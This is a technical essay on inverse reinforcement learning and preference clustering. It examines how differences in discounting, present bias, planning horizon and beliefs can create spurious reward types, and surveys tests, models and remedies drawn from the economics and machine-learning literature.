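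The present-bias estimates are also imprecise. The standard error is 0.06 for naive people, as large as the estimate, and 0.07 for sophisticated people. A version with one β for both groups gives 0.08 and fits almost equally well. Another version, which gives time-consistent people a different discount factor from the rest, reverses the order, with β at 0.10 for naive people and 0.05 for sophisticated ones. The data support strong present bias in a large part of this population, given the model, but they don't show whether naive or sophisticated people have more of it.

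Fitting a model with several planning types can also produce types that do not exist. In one set of simulations, Mahajan and colleagues gave everyone the same time-consistent preferences and then fitted the model with three types. They estimated β below 1 for two types that did not exist, though imprecisely. They argue that such false types would have shown much milder present bias than they found in Odisha.

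## Checking whether a reward type reflects different values

The definition of a spurious reward type assumes that discounting is part of how people plan, not what they want. Choice data can't show whether that is right, because the question is partly ethical. In the two-goal example, B values the near reward at 1 and the far one at 3, but usually takes the near one because B's discount factor is 0.6. If B's impatience is a mistake, A and B want the same things, and an assistant should help both of them get the far reward. If impatience is one of B's values, they want different things, and steering B towards the far reward would override B's wishes.

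The inferred far reward of 0.91 misdescribes B on either view, because B would gladly take that reward sooner. The two views differ on whether A and B belong in the same group.

### Is impatience a mistake?

Greene's *'Pure' Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* describes someone who would rather have one cookie now than two tomorrow, but would rather have two cookies in eight days than one in seven. A time neutralist thinks the first choice is irrational if it is made even partly because the single cookie comes sooner. Social scientists usually accept any steady rate of discounting and object only to the combination of the two choices, because in a week this person will prefer the single cookie. A permissivist sees nothing wrong with either choice.

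Greene, a time neutralist, argues that people who discount their own future pleasure choose, for an arbitrary reason, lives that are worse by their own standards. Callender (2021), in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, finds the same view among early economists. William Stanley Jevons thought that a person of perfect good sense would allow for uncertainty but otherwise weigh future pleasures the same as present ones.

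The case for exponential discounting rests largely on a 1955 result by the economist Robert Strotz. Only exponential discounters can be sure of sticking to their plans, so nobody can profit from their changes of mind. Callender replies that profiting from other discounters requires knowing when they will change their minds and at what price, and few people know that. Tastes and information also change, so people have no general duty to want what they wanted earlier. Greene finds much of this convincing, but concludes that the right standard is no discounting.

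Callender thinks that whether discounting is rational depends on the circumstances. In the marshmallow experiments, children could have a small treat now or a better one if they waited, but the experimenter didn't say how long the wait would be. Callender cites work arguing that taking the small treat is often rational under such uncertainty. The economist Irving Fisher thought that poverty makes impatience partly rational, because present needs become more pressing.

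All sides accept risk as a good reason to discount. Suppose B is as patient as A but thinks each step of waiting has a 37% chance of losing the reward. B's effective discount factor is then 0.95 × 0.63, or about 0.6, and B's choices are the same as before. B is no more impatient than A if the risk is real, and has a false belief that information could correct if it isn't. An analyst should therefore find out why B discounts before asking whether B's impatience is a value.

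### Which of a person's choices should count?

Present bias raises a further problem, because the same person wants different things at different times. In the gym example, exercising has a reward of −16 and its benefits have a reward of 30. If β is 0.5 and γ is 1, a member values exercising in advance at 0.5 × (−16 + 30) = 7. At the gym door, the value is −16 + 0.5 × 30 = −1, so the member goes home.

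O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, would judge this person's welfare by long-run utility, which sets β to 1 but keeps ordinary discounting. By that measure, exercising is worth 14 and going home is a mistake. They acknowledge that economists have no agreed criterion, but note that long-run utility often gives the same answer as a criterion that considers the person's view at every date.

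Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, set out the arguments for trusting each choice. The earlier choice may be the better guide because the person makes it away from temptation. But people may appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and think about it too abstractly beforehand. Bernheim and Rangel argue that choices alone can't settle this. Their criterion ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. The member's choices conflict, so the criterion ranks neither exercising nor going home above the other.

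This criterion is hard to apply to softmax choosers because they choose every option some of the time. Read literally, it would rank none of their options, so the analyst would first have to decide which choices are errors. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to exclude some choices but want a good justification for each exclusion.

Applied to the examples, with noise set aside, these views give different verdicts on the same two splits:

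| View | A and B, who differ in steady impatience | Consistent and present-biased gym-goers |
|---|---|---|
| Time neutrality | Spurious | Spurious |
| The long-run self decides | Real | Spurious |
| The choosing self decides | Real | Real |
| Only consistent choices count | Real | Undecided |

The choice of view also affects which people an analyst should separate. A sophisticated gym-goer with β = 0.5 and γ = 1 behaves exactly like a steady discounter with γ = 0.5, so a clustering method puts them in one type. By the long-run criterion, they need different advice, because joining and exercising is worth 13 to the first and −1.5 to the second. A time neutralist would advise both to join, and so would accept a single type.

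### Predictions for each cause

Knowing what caused a split into reward types is useful whichever view an analyst takes. Many splits will reflect real differences in taste. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn against using present bias to explain too much, and think that differences in how much people smoke are far more likely to come from tastes, prices and peer pressure.

The following table lists proposed tests that nobody appears to have run on inferred reward types. The predictions come from the two-goal example, not from measurements. They assume that the analyst normally uses a discount factor of 0.95 and that the data for refitting include several delays, some with the near reward available immediately.

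| Test | Different reward | Steeper discounting | Present bias | Short horizon | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refit at several discount factors | One reward fits all delays at 0.95 | One reward fits all delays at a lower factor | No factor fits | No factor fits | One reward fits all delays at 0.95 |
| Move only the far reward further away | Inferred value stays the same | Inferred value changes gradually | Inferred value hardly changes | Inferred value collapses at the horizon | Inferred value stays the same |
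| Delay both rewards equally | Choices hardly change | Choices drift towards 50% | Choices switch to the far reward | Choices switch to the near reward, then go to 50% | Choices hardly change |
| Make the far reward bigger | More people take it | More people take it | More people take it | No change if it is out of range | More people take it |
| Correct people's information | No change | No change | No change | Probably no change | Choices change |
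| Use the inferred reward to predict choices at new delays | Works | Fails | Fails if the near reward stops being immediate | Fails if the far reward comes into range | Works |

We need two more people to work through the row on delaying both rewards. F is as patient as A but truly values the far reward at only 0.91. G has A's tastes and discount factor, but also a present bias of β = 0.3. The others are B, who discounts steeply, D, who looks three steps ahead, and E, who thinks the far reward has only a 0.2 chance of existing. The table shows how often each person takes the far reward, which always comes three steps after the near one.

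| | Near reward now | Near reward in 1 step | Near reward in 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, different reward | 39% | 40% | 41% |
| B, steeper discounting | 33% | 40% | 48% |
| G, present bias | 39% | 71% | 68% |
| D, short horizon | 98% | 12% | 50% |
| E, false belief | 27% | 28% | 31% |

When the near reward is available immediately, F and G behave almost identically. Delaying both rewards by one step makes their choices differ, because G's present bias then reduces both rewards equally. The same delay pushes the far reward beyond D's horizon, so D's choices shift in the opposite direction from G's. B's choices move towards 50% as both rewards lose their value, but B never prefers the far one. At every delay, E behaves like someone who values the far reward less, and only the information test would distinguish E from such a person.

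### Changing delays with real people

The lecture slides *Behavioural Economics* report an experiment of this kind by McClure, Ericson and colleagues (2007) with very thirsty people. When they were offered juice now or twice as much in five minutes, 40% waited for the larger amount. When the experimenters moved both options back by 20 minutes, 70% chose to wait. The change is close to G's, but these percentages are averages over a whole group. To test a reward type, the analyst would have to run the experiment separately on the members of each type.

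Two common experimental designs would spoil this test. Some researchers delay every option slightly so that people trust all the payments equally, but this also removes the immediate option that reveals present bias. Others offer money, but someone who can borrow and save should take whichever payment is worth more at market interest rates, however impatient they are to spend it. O'Donoghue and Rabin therefore favour experiments with real effort, and cite one that found present bias for effort but not for money.

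Offering people a binding contract is a less reliable test, since buying one was almost no evidence of sophistication in the bed-net study.

### Refitting at several discount factors

Refitting needs no new experiment. The analyst repeats the clustering at several assumed discount factors and checks whether the same people stay together.

Groups that stay the same when the assumed discount factor changes are weak evidence of different values. If everyone faces only the four-step version of the two-goal task, and the near reward is fixed at 1, the inferred far rewards for A and B are 3.00 and 0.91 at an assumed factor of 0.95, 5.60 and 1.44 at 0.8, and 16.2 and 3.00 at 0.6. A and B value the rewards identically, but they are assigned to different types each time because they behave differently.

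The test becomes more informative if the analyst enters each person's choices at different delays as separate records. At a discount factor of 0.95, A's records for two, four and six steps agree and B's don't. At 0.6, B's records all give a far reward of 3, while A's give 6.5, 16.2 and 39.8. A's and B's records agree at different discount factors, which points to a difference in patience. F's records would agree at 0.95, as A's do.

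The length of a time step provides another check. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that someone who steadily discounts by 1% a day would give a reward a year away less than 3% of the weight of an immediate one, and they think nobody discounts this way. If a type's records agree only at a low discount factor and the steps are short, steady impatience is an unlikely explanation.

The discount factor that predicts behaviour best may not be the true one. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried 20 discount factors on simulated experts in four kinds of grid world. They fitted a reward to 80% of each expert's choices and tested it on the rest. The true discount factor was 0.99, but lower values gave better predictions, whatever the amount of data.

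They explain this as protection against overfitting. In their setup, a model with a lower discount factor can produce fewer different behaviours, so it has less room to fit chance patterns in a small dataset. The best-predicting discount factor can therefore be too low even when the expert is patient. An analyst who read it as a measure of patience would underestimate the expert's patience, which is the opposite of mistaking B's impatience for a dislike of the far reward.

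### Changing stakes and information

Raising the far reward from 3 to 300 would persuade B but have no effect on D, so varying the stakes mainly helps to detect short horizons. It can't distinguish B from F, because both would take a large enough reward.

Correcting people's information addresses the remaining confusion between F and E. E would start taking the far reward once told it is there, while F would behave as before. Likewise, if the walker in Steinhardt and Evans's café example still sets out after learning that the café is closed, they probably want the walk rather than a drink.

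The test works only if people believe what they are told. Telling them can also change more than their beliefs about the facts. Mentioning the far reward to D might prompt D to think further ahead than usual. A naive gym-goer who learned that they would go home without exercising might not buy a membership, even though their present bias had not changed.

### Trying the inferred rewards on a new task

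An analyst can also use each type's inferred reward to predict what its members will do in a task that was not used for fitting. The far reward of 0.91, inferred from the four-step task, implies that people will take that reward 43% of the time when it is two steps away. F does so, but B takes it 72% of the time.

The new task has to change whatever the analyst suspects of causing the split. Moving the far reward closer would not expose E's false belief, because E's inferred reward is the same at every distance.

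Accurate predictions on the original task don't establish that a reward type reflects different values. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model that assumes this person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. Testing the model on a new task where the boring work leads nowhere would immediately reveal the mistake.

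Yao and colleagues came closest to running this test. They took the rewards that fitted two simulated experts and tried them on variants of the original task, which changed both the discount factor and how reliably actions worked. Because they had written the true reward function, they could measure how much true reward an agent would lose by following each inferred one. With real people, the analyst doesn't know the true reward and can only check whether the predicted choices are right.

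### Which differences a task can reveal

Some tasks can't reveal the differences an analyst is looking for. In *Discovering User Types*, Ankile, Ham and colleagues (2023) studied this problem using simulated users, with health apps such as physical therapy programmes in mind. The users all had the same reward function but differed in their discount factor and confidence, meaning the probability they assigned to an action having its intended effect.

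For each combination of discount factor and confidence, Ankile and colleagues worked out the user's best behaviour. They plotted the results as a behaviour map, with the discount factor on one axis and confidence on the other. All the users in one region of the map behave in the same way, so watching them do that task can't tell them apart. The maps for three simple grid worlds were quite different:

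- **Big-Small world.** Users choose between a small reward nearby and a bigger one further away, as in the two-goal example. Users with low and high discount factors behaved differently, but confidence generally made no difference.
- **Cliff world.** Users can take a short path beside a cliff or a longer, safer one. Confidence affected the choice for the most far-sighted users but not for the most short-sighted.
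- **Wall world.** Users can pass through a costly wall or take a longer route around it. Behaviour switched twice as the discount factor rose, so the most and least patient users acted alike. Presumably the least patient avoid the immediate cost of the wall, and the most patient don't mind the detour.

An analyst who used only the Wall world could therefore put the most and least patient people in one type and everyone else in another. In the Big-Small world, an analyst would usually miss low confidence. E's doubts do show up in the two-goal example, but they concern only the far reward, while confidence in these simulations applies to every move.

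Combining tasks can help tell users apart. When Ankile and colleagues added an option to give up early to the Cliff world, the new map combined the boundaries of the Cliff and Big-Small maps. The users in all these simulations always took the option they judged best. If they chose by softmax instead, users within one region could differ in how often they took each option, so a large dataset might separate some of them.

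These maps keep the reward function fixed, so they show how many groups people with the same wants could form, but not whether people with different wants could form the same groups. An analyst could check this by adding an axis for the size of the far reward. Wherever a smaller far reward and a lower discount factor led to the same behaviour, the task could not separate them, and the analyst could choose a better task before collecting data.

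## Models with shared rewards and individual planning

An analyst can try to prevent spurious reward types, rather than look for them after clustering. The direct way is to group people only by what they want, and to let each person have their own discount factor, present bias, foresight, beliefs and noise level. This removes many false splits, but a model that can attribute any difference in behaviour to planning may merge people who want different things.

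### Grouping people by reward alone

Let η stand for all of one person's planning parameters. The model assumes that the data came about in five steps:

1. The population has a distribution of planning parameters, h(η | ψ). Its shape depends on a few unknown numbers ψ, such as the average discount factor and how much people vary around it.
2. Each reward type k has a vector of reward weights w_k, which comes from a normal prior as before.
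3. Each person joins a type by the same Dirichlet process rule as before.
4. Each person gets their own η from h, whatever their reward type.
5. Each person plans with their type's weights and their own η, and chooses by softmax.

The model sorts people instead of trajectories, so all of a person's records share one reward type and one η.

In the usual method, as Katupilla and Lakshminath implement it, everyone has the same discount factor γ̂ and noise level σ̂. If τ_i is everything that person i did and M_k is the number of other members of type k, the odds that the person belongs to that type are proportional to

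M_k × p(τ_i | w_k, γ̂, σ̂)

If the analyst knew the person's own planning parameters, η_i would simply replace γ̂ and σ̂. Since the analyst doesn't know them, the new rule averages over all the values they could take, and gives more weight to the common ones:

M_k × ∫ p(τ_i | w_k, η) h(η | ψ) dη

The same change applies to the odds of starting a new type. After assigning everyone to a type, the sampler draws a plausible η for each person, then updates ψ and the reward weights. The average over η has to cover a person's whole record, because averaging separately for each choice would describe someone whose patience changes from one choice to the next.

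Suppose B has made 20 choices in the two-goal example, with the far reward four steps away, and has chosen the far reward eight times. B and the other 19 people are all assigned to a type that values the far reward at 3. With the discount factor fixed at 0.95, B's choices are about 14 billion times more likely under a far reward of 0.91 than under one of 3, so the sampler will almost certainly move B to a suitable new type once it proposes one.

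Now suppose that half the population has a discount factor of 0.95 and half has 0.6, and that the model accounts for this. A far reward of 3 then explains B's record well, because B could be in the impatient half. A far reward of 0.91 makes the record only about 1.5 times more likely. With α = 1, the prior odds are 19 to 1 in favour of the existing type, so B stays in that type about 93% of the time, even when the sampler proposes exactly 0.91 for the new type.

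The model assumes that what people want is unrelated to how they plan, which may be wrong. In Mahajan and colleagues' estimates, the households with consistent time preferences also got more utility from bed nets. The analyst could let h differ between reward types, but then two groups with the same rewards but different patience could again be classified as separate reward types.

### What it costs to compute

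Katupilla and Lakshminath's main run took 134 seconds, and planning took up most of each sweep. Every new set of Q values requires 100 rounds of calculation, and the new model needs a separate set for each combination of reward weights and planning parameters. If planning accounted for all the run time, trying ten discount factors would take about 22 minutes, and trying every combination of ten values for each of five planning parameters would take about five months.

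A faster method would draw 50 sets of planning parameters from h in each sweep and use the same 50 for everyone, which would take about two hours. However, only a narrow range of parameters fits a long record, and 50 draws could easily miss that range.

The sampler could also avoid the average by storing a current η for each person and updating it separately from the person's type. With long records, this version can get stuck. If B is assigned to a type with a far reward of 0.91 and has a current discount factor of 0.95, changing only the type or only the discount factor makes the fit much worse, so the sampler would have to change both at once to reach the correct answer.

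The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of people, because the model averages over each person's parameters separately. Yao and colleagues instead search for all the experts' discount factors together. For three experts, trying every combination in steps of 0.01 would mean checking a million combinations, but a search that learned from earlier attempts needed only about 100.

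### Merging people who want different things

F, who is as patient as A but values the far reward at only 0.91, behaves just like B when that reward is four steps away. An analyst who fixed the discount factor at 0.95 would describe F correctly. The flexible model can't distinguish F's record from B's, so it keeps F in the type with a far reward of 3, as it does B.

Estimating h from the data doesn't solve this. One reward type with two levels of patience fits A and F exactly, and so do two reward types with one level of patience. Collecting more four-step choices won't distinguish these explanations, so which one the analyst infers depends on the priors.

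Moving the far reward makes B and F behave differently:

| | Both rewards one step away | Far reward two steps away | Four steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: far reward 3, discount factor 0.6 | 92% | 72% | 40% | 28% |
| F: far reward 0.91, discount factor 0.95 | 46% | 43% | 40% | 36% |
| Far reward 3, discount factor 0.24 | 72% | 47% | 39% | 38% |

At two steps, the model can no longer explain F's choices with B's parameters. But the last row shows that it can come close with a far reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.24. Suppose ten people like B and ten like F face only the two-, four- and six-step tasks, and the model treats every discount factor as equally plausible. Each person would need to make well over a thousand choices before the evidence for two types outweighed the higher prior probability of one type.

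Putting both rewards at the same distance works much better. Anyone who values the far reward at 3 then takes it more than half the time, however impatient they are, while F takes it 46% of the time. If half the choices were like this and half were four-step choices, a little over a hundred choices per person would be enough.

Choosing informative tasks therefore matters more than collecting a lot of data. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that demonstrations from sufficiently different environments can yield a reward that works in new ones, even if the demonstrations don't fully identify the true reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that chooses the environments automatically. It first cycles through all the available ones to estimate the reward reliably, then picks those that should most reduce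 the remaining uncertainty. This greatly reduced the number of demonstrations needed. For people like B and F, such a method would also have to account for uncertainty about how they plan.

### Can behaviour alone separate wants from planning?

Better tasks can separate B from F because the model allows only a few kinds of planning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an analyst could infer if people might plan in any way at all. They call the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour a planner, and they assume that the analyst already knows what the person would do in every situation. More observations therefore can't help. Their argument has four premises:

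1. Any reward function can explain any behaviour. For example, a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed behaviour is compatible with all of them.
2. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd. A person may want nothing and act by rote. They may consider only immediate rewards and like whatever they happen to do in each situation. Or they may dislike whatever they do and always choose the worst option.
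3. Every explanation has a mirror image that is about as simple. If a person tries to get what they want, the same behaviour fits someone who wants the opposite and tries to avoid getting it.
4. Any explanation that people would find reasonable is more complicated than the absurd ones.

A preference for simple explanations would therefore lead the analyst to an absurd one. An assistant that acts on that explanation risks a large loss. If it knows only the person's behaviour, then whatever it does, some reward function compatible with that behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

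The first premise has a one-line proof, but the argument for the second and third depends on using a reasonable programming language. Simplicity here is the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Any such program also determines the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone, and the programs for the absurd explanations are only slightly longer than that. The language has to be reasonable because someone could invent one that expresses the correct explanation in a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered measures that include running time and reached the same conclusion.

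The fourth premise is a conjecture, but there are good reasons to believe it. A reasonable explanation has to specify the exact strength of every bias. For example, it would have to account for why seeing an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is rational, and may change their minds when someone argues with them. So a particular explanation seems to contain information that the behaviour doesn't supply.

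When people are clustered by reward function, their behaviour alone is compatible with any number of reward types, from one to the number of people. A single reward function can explain everyone's behaviour if each person can have any planner, but if everyone considers only immediate rewards, each different pattern of behaviour needs its own reward function.

### What the analyst has to add

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an analyst needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, which observation alone can't supply. They point out that people often agree about one another's wants and mistakes, so people must already share some of these assumptions. The replies to their argument propose different assumptions.

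One reply is to assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This rules out explanations that need a new planner for every distance to the far reward, but it doesn't rule out the mirror image. Assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want rules out the mirror image too. In the flexible model, the distribution h builds in this second assumption if it makes very poor planning rare.

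An analyst can also first learn how people plan in tasks where the reward is obvious, as Reddy and colleagues did with their landing game. This works only if people plan the same way in the tasks whose rewards the analyst wants to infer.

Asking people what they want is often easier. F could say whether they would prefer the near or the far reward if both came at the same time. But an answer is also behaviour, so the analyst has to assume people mostly mean what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann note that changing the order of questions can change how people describe their values.

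They also suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to match Bob's bet. Alice may want to win the money or to lose on purpose to flatter Bob. Wanting to win is more likely if Alice estimates the chance of winning from the cards, and wanting to lose is more likely if Alice judges only from Bob's manner. With a computer program, the analyst could read the code, provided its labels mean what they appear to mean. With a person, the analyst would have to interpret brain activity.

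None of these replies refutes the argument, because each still needs some assumption from outside the data. But some assumptions are much easier to defend than others. Hardly anyone would object to assuming that F gives an honest answer about two rewards, but it is hard to justify assuming that everyone has a discount factor of 0.95.

### Learning how people plan from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* tested the replies that rely on shared structure, known tasks and near-optimal planning. Shah and colleagues simulated twelve demonstrators on random 14 by 14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or penalty. Six of the demonstrators were a perfect planner, a naive present-biased planner, a sophisticated present-biased planner, a short-sighted planner, an overconfident planner and an underconfident planner. The other six were noisy versions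 of these.

For each demonstrator, the analyst had 8,000 demonstrations and used a neural network to represent the planner. One method trained the network on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then inferred the rewards for the remaining 1,000. The other method had no known rewards. It first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner on simulated data, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations. The score was the fraction of the maximum true reward that an agent would collect if it planned perfectly using the inferred reward.

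| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assume softmax noise | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn both together, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learn both together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The inferred rewards were almost useless without some assumption about how well people plan. Given such an assumption, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong planner.

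The neural network itself introduced a lot of error. For the perfect planner, an exact calculation scored 98.1%, while the two learning methods scored 86.9% and 88.5%. The exact calculation also scored at least 96% for the noise-free naive and sophisticated demonstrators, although it did not account for their bias. But it averaged only 71.9% over all twelve demonstrators, so it must have scored poorly on some of the others.

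These scores are weak evidence about reward types, because an agent can score well on these grids by knowing only where the best square is. Two inferred rewards could both score highly and still differ enough for a clustering method to separate them. Collecting 8,000 demonstrations from each person is also infeasible, so a practical version would have to learn much of the planner from the whole population.

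### Recent methods

Yao and colleagues left for future work a method in which both rewards and planning horizons vary. Nobody seems to have published one that groups people by reward while giving each person a separate planning model. Mahajan and colleagues' bed-net study comes close, but each of its types combines one set of tastes with one attitude to time, so a naive household and a time-consistent one can't belong to the same reward type.

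Other recent methods let either rewards or planning vary, but not both. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) clusters demonstrations and learns separate reward weights for each group, along with rules that everyone must obey. It uses the same maximum entropy model of behaviour for every group. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) extends Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' clustering method to records with hundreds of continuous measurements, such as those from tutoring software and hospitals. It also explains differences between people with different reward functions.

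*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) treats every demonstrator's behaviour as a mixture of the same good behaviour and the same poor behaviour, in proportions that depend on skill. Because only skill varies between demonstrators, the model would have to treat someone with a different goal as less skilled. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) keeps one reward function but lets the person's attention to different features vary between the initial demonstrations and later ones that the robot requests.

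*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates a shared reward function from people's preferences between answers, together with a measure of how consistently they choose. The analyst has to fix part of this measure in advance because larger rewards and less noise have the same effect on choices. Even then, the best estimate can be hard to find, since an ordinary search may stop at a local optimum. A model with individual discount factors, beliefs and noise levels would probably face the same difficulty in more dimensions.

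### Making the clustering less sensitive

An analyst who can't model individual planning can make the clustering more tolerant of small errors. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, assume that the observed data are a slightly distorted version of data that the model would describe correctly. Their method looks for parameters that would produce data close to the observed data, instead of data that match it exactly. In the version they use most, this roughly means raising the likelihood to the power

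1/(1 + n/c)

where n is the number of data points and c sets the tolerance. The n points then count as only nc/(n + c) points, which is always less than c.

They drew up to 10,000 points from two lopsided clusters and fitted a mixture of normal distributions. The usual method found more components as the data grew, but with c = 100 the estimate stayed at two. They also analysed the velocities of 4,215 galaxies. Values of c from about 100 to 500 gave groups that matched the three or four visible in a plot, while the usual method split those groups into many smaller ones.

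In the two-goal example, suppose the analyst sets c at 500 and counts each choice as a data point, much as Miller and Dunson count each step of a time series. Separating people with discount factors of 0.95 and 0.9 gains about 0.006 nats per choice, so the evidence can never exceed about 3 nats and the prior keeps them together. Separating A from B gains about 0.2 nats per choice, or up to 100 nats, so that split remains. The real split between A and F also remains, because it looks exactly like the split between A and B in the four-step task. Coarsening removes small splits and keeps large ones, whether or not they are spurious.

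The analyst also has to choose c by judgement, because Miller and Dunson had no way to estimate it from the data. They suggest trying a range of values. If the model is correct, coarsening makes the answer less precise. The usual step of assigning each record to a cluster doesn't carry over easily, because the power applies to a sum over all the clusters. Miller and Dunson therefore used a different sampler and capped the number of components.

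Another remedy is to give the components more flexible shapes. *Coarsened mixtures of hierarchical skew normal kernels for flow cytometry analyses* (2020) combines lopsided components with coarsening to sort cells into types, since real groups of cells rarely have a simple shape. For reward types, the model with individual planning is a mixture with richer components, because each type covers a range of behaviour. But a component broad enough to include A and B would also include F, and Cai and colleagues note that even estimating the shape of each component from the data would not simply stop the number of components from growing.

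### Merging types that recommend the same actions

An assistant may need to know only which actions a reward function recommends. If so, the analyst can find the best actions for each inferred reward, using the same discount factor for all of them, and merge the types whose best actions match. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* proves that using the logarithm of a person's choice probabilities as the reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between rewards that differ only by potential shaping. The proof assumes the discount factor is known.

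At an assumed discount factor of 0.95, merging removes the smaller false splits in the two-goal example. For people with discount factors of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the inferred values still make the far reward the better choice, so they join A's type, as does the careless chooser. B's inferred value of 0.91 makes the near reward the better choice, so B stays in a separate type. An assistant would then direct B away from the far reward, which B values at 3.

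Merged types are valid only for the decision the analyst used to compare them. If one person values the far reward at 1.5 and another values it at 3, both should choose it over a near reward of 1. If the near reward rose to 2, only the second person should still choose the far one.
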